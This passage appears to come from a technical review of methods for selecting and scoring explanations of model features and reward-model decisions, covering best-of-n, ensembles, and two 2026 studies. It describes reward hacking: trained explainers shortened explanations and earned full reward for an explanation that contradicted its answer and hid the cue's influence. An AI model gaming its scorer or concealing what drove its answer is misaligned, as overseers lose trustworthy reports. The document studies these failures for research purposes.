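| Explanation | Fidelity | Score | Unfamiliarity | Soft, λ = 1 | Cautious, λ = 0.5 | Cautious, λ = 1 |
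|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list of phrases from the scoring texts | 0.10 | **1.8** | 2.0 | 36% | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 27% | **1.45** | 1.40 |
| "The word 'stop'" | 0.32 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 22% | 1.40 | **1.50** |
| "'Stop' after 'don't'" | 0.82 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 11% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Encouragement to keep going" | 0.20 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 3% | −0.60 | −0.40 |
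| "Commands and requests" | 0.05 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1% | −1.10 | −0.80 |

Plain best-of-6 picks the list of phrases, which fits the scoring texts and little else. Its expected fidelity is 0.10, compared with 0.42 for a random choice and 0.47 for soft selection. Soft selection still picks the list more often than any other candidate. It improves on plain selection without detecting that the list is wrong, because it sometimes picks other high-scoring candidates, and several of these are much better. Choosing at random from the top three also gives 0.47.

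Caution selects the correct explanation when λ is 0.5, because the list is so unusual that its penalty outweighs its advantage in score. When λ is 1, caution selects "the word 'stop'", which is simpler and more familiar but too broad. It selects the correct explanation only when λ is between about 0.16 and 0.67. The penalty alone selects "commands and requests", the least faithful explanation in the pool.

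Using fewer candidates also works well here. If the pipeline draws two of the six at random and keeps the higher-scoring one, expected fidelity is 0.49, slightly more than soft selection achieves at any λ. One invented pool isn't enough to rank the methods in general, but it shows why every comparison should include plain best-of-n with a smaller n.

A rule that selects at random can also give two people different explanations of the same feature, even when they run it on the same pool. A published database should therefore record the random seed, or store the whole top group so that readers can see whether its explanations agree.

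### Ensembles and the errors they share

A different approach is to improve the scores themselves. An ensemble scores each candidate with several models and combines the scores, such as by taking the average or the lowest. Either rule helps when one scorer makes a mistake that the others don't. Suppose three scorers rate three explanations as follows.

| Explanation | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Average | Lowest |
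|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by scorer 1 only | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Overrated by all three | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Scorer 1 alone would select the first explanation. The ensemble rejects it under either rule, but selects the second explanation instead of the faithful one. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement wouldn't help, because the scorers all give the second explanation similar scores that are too high.

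The early experiments on chat responses fit this pattern. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that averaging five reward models did not prevent overoptimization when the training labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?*, a paper from the same year, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The nine language-model judges discussed earlier were worth about two independent ones, so averaging nine such scorers would reduce the standard deviation of the error by only about a third.

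These figures come from judges of text, and no one has tested how much an ensemble improves the selection of neuron descriptions. An ensemble should help more if its members have opposite biases, as detection and generation do. But if generation is part of the score, it can no longer serve as the fidelity check, so the pipeline needs another one.

### Scoring what an explanation mentions

Two 2026 studies did test their repairs on explanations. Both change something and observe what the explained model does, so the score includes evidence that can't come from the explanation's text.

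In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) add a word or an opinion to a question, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the addition. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if both happen or neither does, and 0 otherwise. By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues' disclaimers lower an explanation's score whether it admits using the cue or hides it.

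A simpler measure would count mentions only in cases where the answer changed, and an explainer could get a perfect result by mentioning everything. Cheah and colleagues evaluate with the correlation between influence and mention over all cases. Suppose the addition changes 500 of 1,000 answers. An explainer that mentions it in 400 of those cases and in 100 of the others has a correlation of

(400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / (500 × 500) = 0.6.

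If the explainer always mentions the addition, or never does, the numerator of the correlation is zero. The correlation is then undefined, but Cheah and colleagues count it as zero. The training reward can still be high for such an explainer. If the addition changed only 20 percent of answers, an explainer that never mentioned it would earn 80 percent of the possible reward. Cheah and colleagues therefore balance the data so that half the additions change the answer, which limits an explainer that always or never mentions the addition to half the possible reward.

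They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using 16 explanations per prompt. Some additions were random words such as "secretly", and others were opinions that always favored a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table shows the correlations before and after training on the same kind of addition.

| Model and addition | New questions, familiar data sets | New data sets |
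|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on familiar data sets are large. On new ones they range from almost nothing for random words to a very strong result for Qwen with opinions. There is little evidence that the models learned a general habit of disclosure. In the paper's text, Llama reaches 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, but the results table lists that figure for training on opinions and testing on random words. For training on random words and testing on opinions, the table lists 0.057, compared with 0.038 before training.

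Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models gamed the scorer by copying more of the question into their explanations, which would have been an easy way to include the added word, or by writing shorter explanations. Copying did not increase, but the explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the added word. Shorter explanations are less likely to contain an unwanted mention, but they give the reader less information.

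A third weakness is that the reward checks only whether the explanation contains the added word. In one of the researchers' examples, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. After the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into one option, the trained Llama model chose a different option, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. It explained that Remy would not worry about accuracy or about giving directions in a "tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer and doesn't say that the added word had any effect, but it received the full reward. The fact-checking reward for activation descriptions has the same weakness because it also relies on matching words. A judge that checked whether the explanation gives the addition as a reason would be stricter, but training could then exploit the judge's errors.

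Before training, the researchers also labeled which additions changed the model's answer, and they didn't update these labels as the model changed. Some of the trained explanations may therefore describe what used to influence the model. Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model. Among candidates with the same answer, the rule would keep those that disclose an influential cue and discard those that hide it. The rule gives only two possible scores, so choosing among the candidates that pass would still require another scorer.

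### Testing explanations by rewriting responses

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the decisions of reward models. Given two responses to a prompt, its explainer writes short statements of what the reward model preferred in the higher-scoring one, such as "provides a step-by-step explanation". For each statement, a language model adds the property to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The statement passes if adding the property raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score.

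One of their examples shows that a faithful explanation can reveal a flaw in the reward model. Two responses give wrong answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the reward model scores the one that reaches v = 24 through a series of steps higher. Adding steps to the other response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the higher-scoring response lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model apparently rewards the steps even when they lead to a wrong answer.

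The explainer first learns to imitate statements written by GPT-4o. It then generates four sets of statements for each pair of responses, and He, Wu and colleagues train it with DPO to prefer those that pass both edits. The table gives the share of statements that passed for 300 new pairs, with FsfairX as the reward model and Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

| Source of the statements | Adding | Removing | Both |
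|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before DPO | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after DPO | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

DPO training improved results by 5 to 16 percentage points in all nine combinations of three reward models and three explainers, but in every combination more than half the statements still failed at least one of their two edits. The test is also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of statements would pass both. A baseline that edited something unrelated to the statement would show how many passes are due to chance, but the study reports none for this test.

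Using the same reward model for training and evaluation is less of a problem here than it would be with a simulator, because the reward model is the thing being explained and a faithful explanation has to match its scores. The weak point is the model that makes the edits. Told to add "clarifying context", it could add correct information or more words, and the reward model might respond to those. Vague statements give the editing model the most freedom, so training could favor them. He, Wu and colleagues used different editing models in training and evaluation, and two language-model judges rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what they should. This reduces the risk, but the two editing models could still make the same unintended changes.

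He, Wu and colleagues also used the statements to repair the reward models. They looked for statements that passed both edits where the reward model disagreed with human preferences. For one reward model, these statements pointed to six suspect properties, including padding, overconfident wording and a polished style. They then took pairs of responses in which people preferred one, added a suspect property to the worse response, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better one. They trained a control version of each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead. The table shows accuracy on a benchmark of responses designed to fool reward models.

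| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Much of the improvement came from additional training of any kind, and the targeted data added 0.4 to 3.1 points. On a test of general judging ability, one model improved by 1.7 points and the other two fell by 0.4 and 1.3.

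The same repair could work for a scorer of neuron descriptions. If comparing winners at small and large n suggests that the scorer rewards quoted phrases, one can add such phrases to descriptions known to be poor and train the scorer to still rank faithful descriptions higher. This would remove only the biases that someone has noticed. The repaired scorer would also rank candidates differently, so n would need recalibrating.
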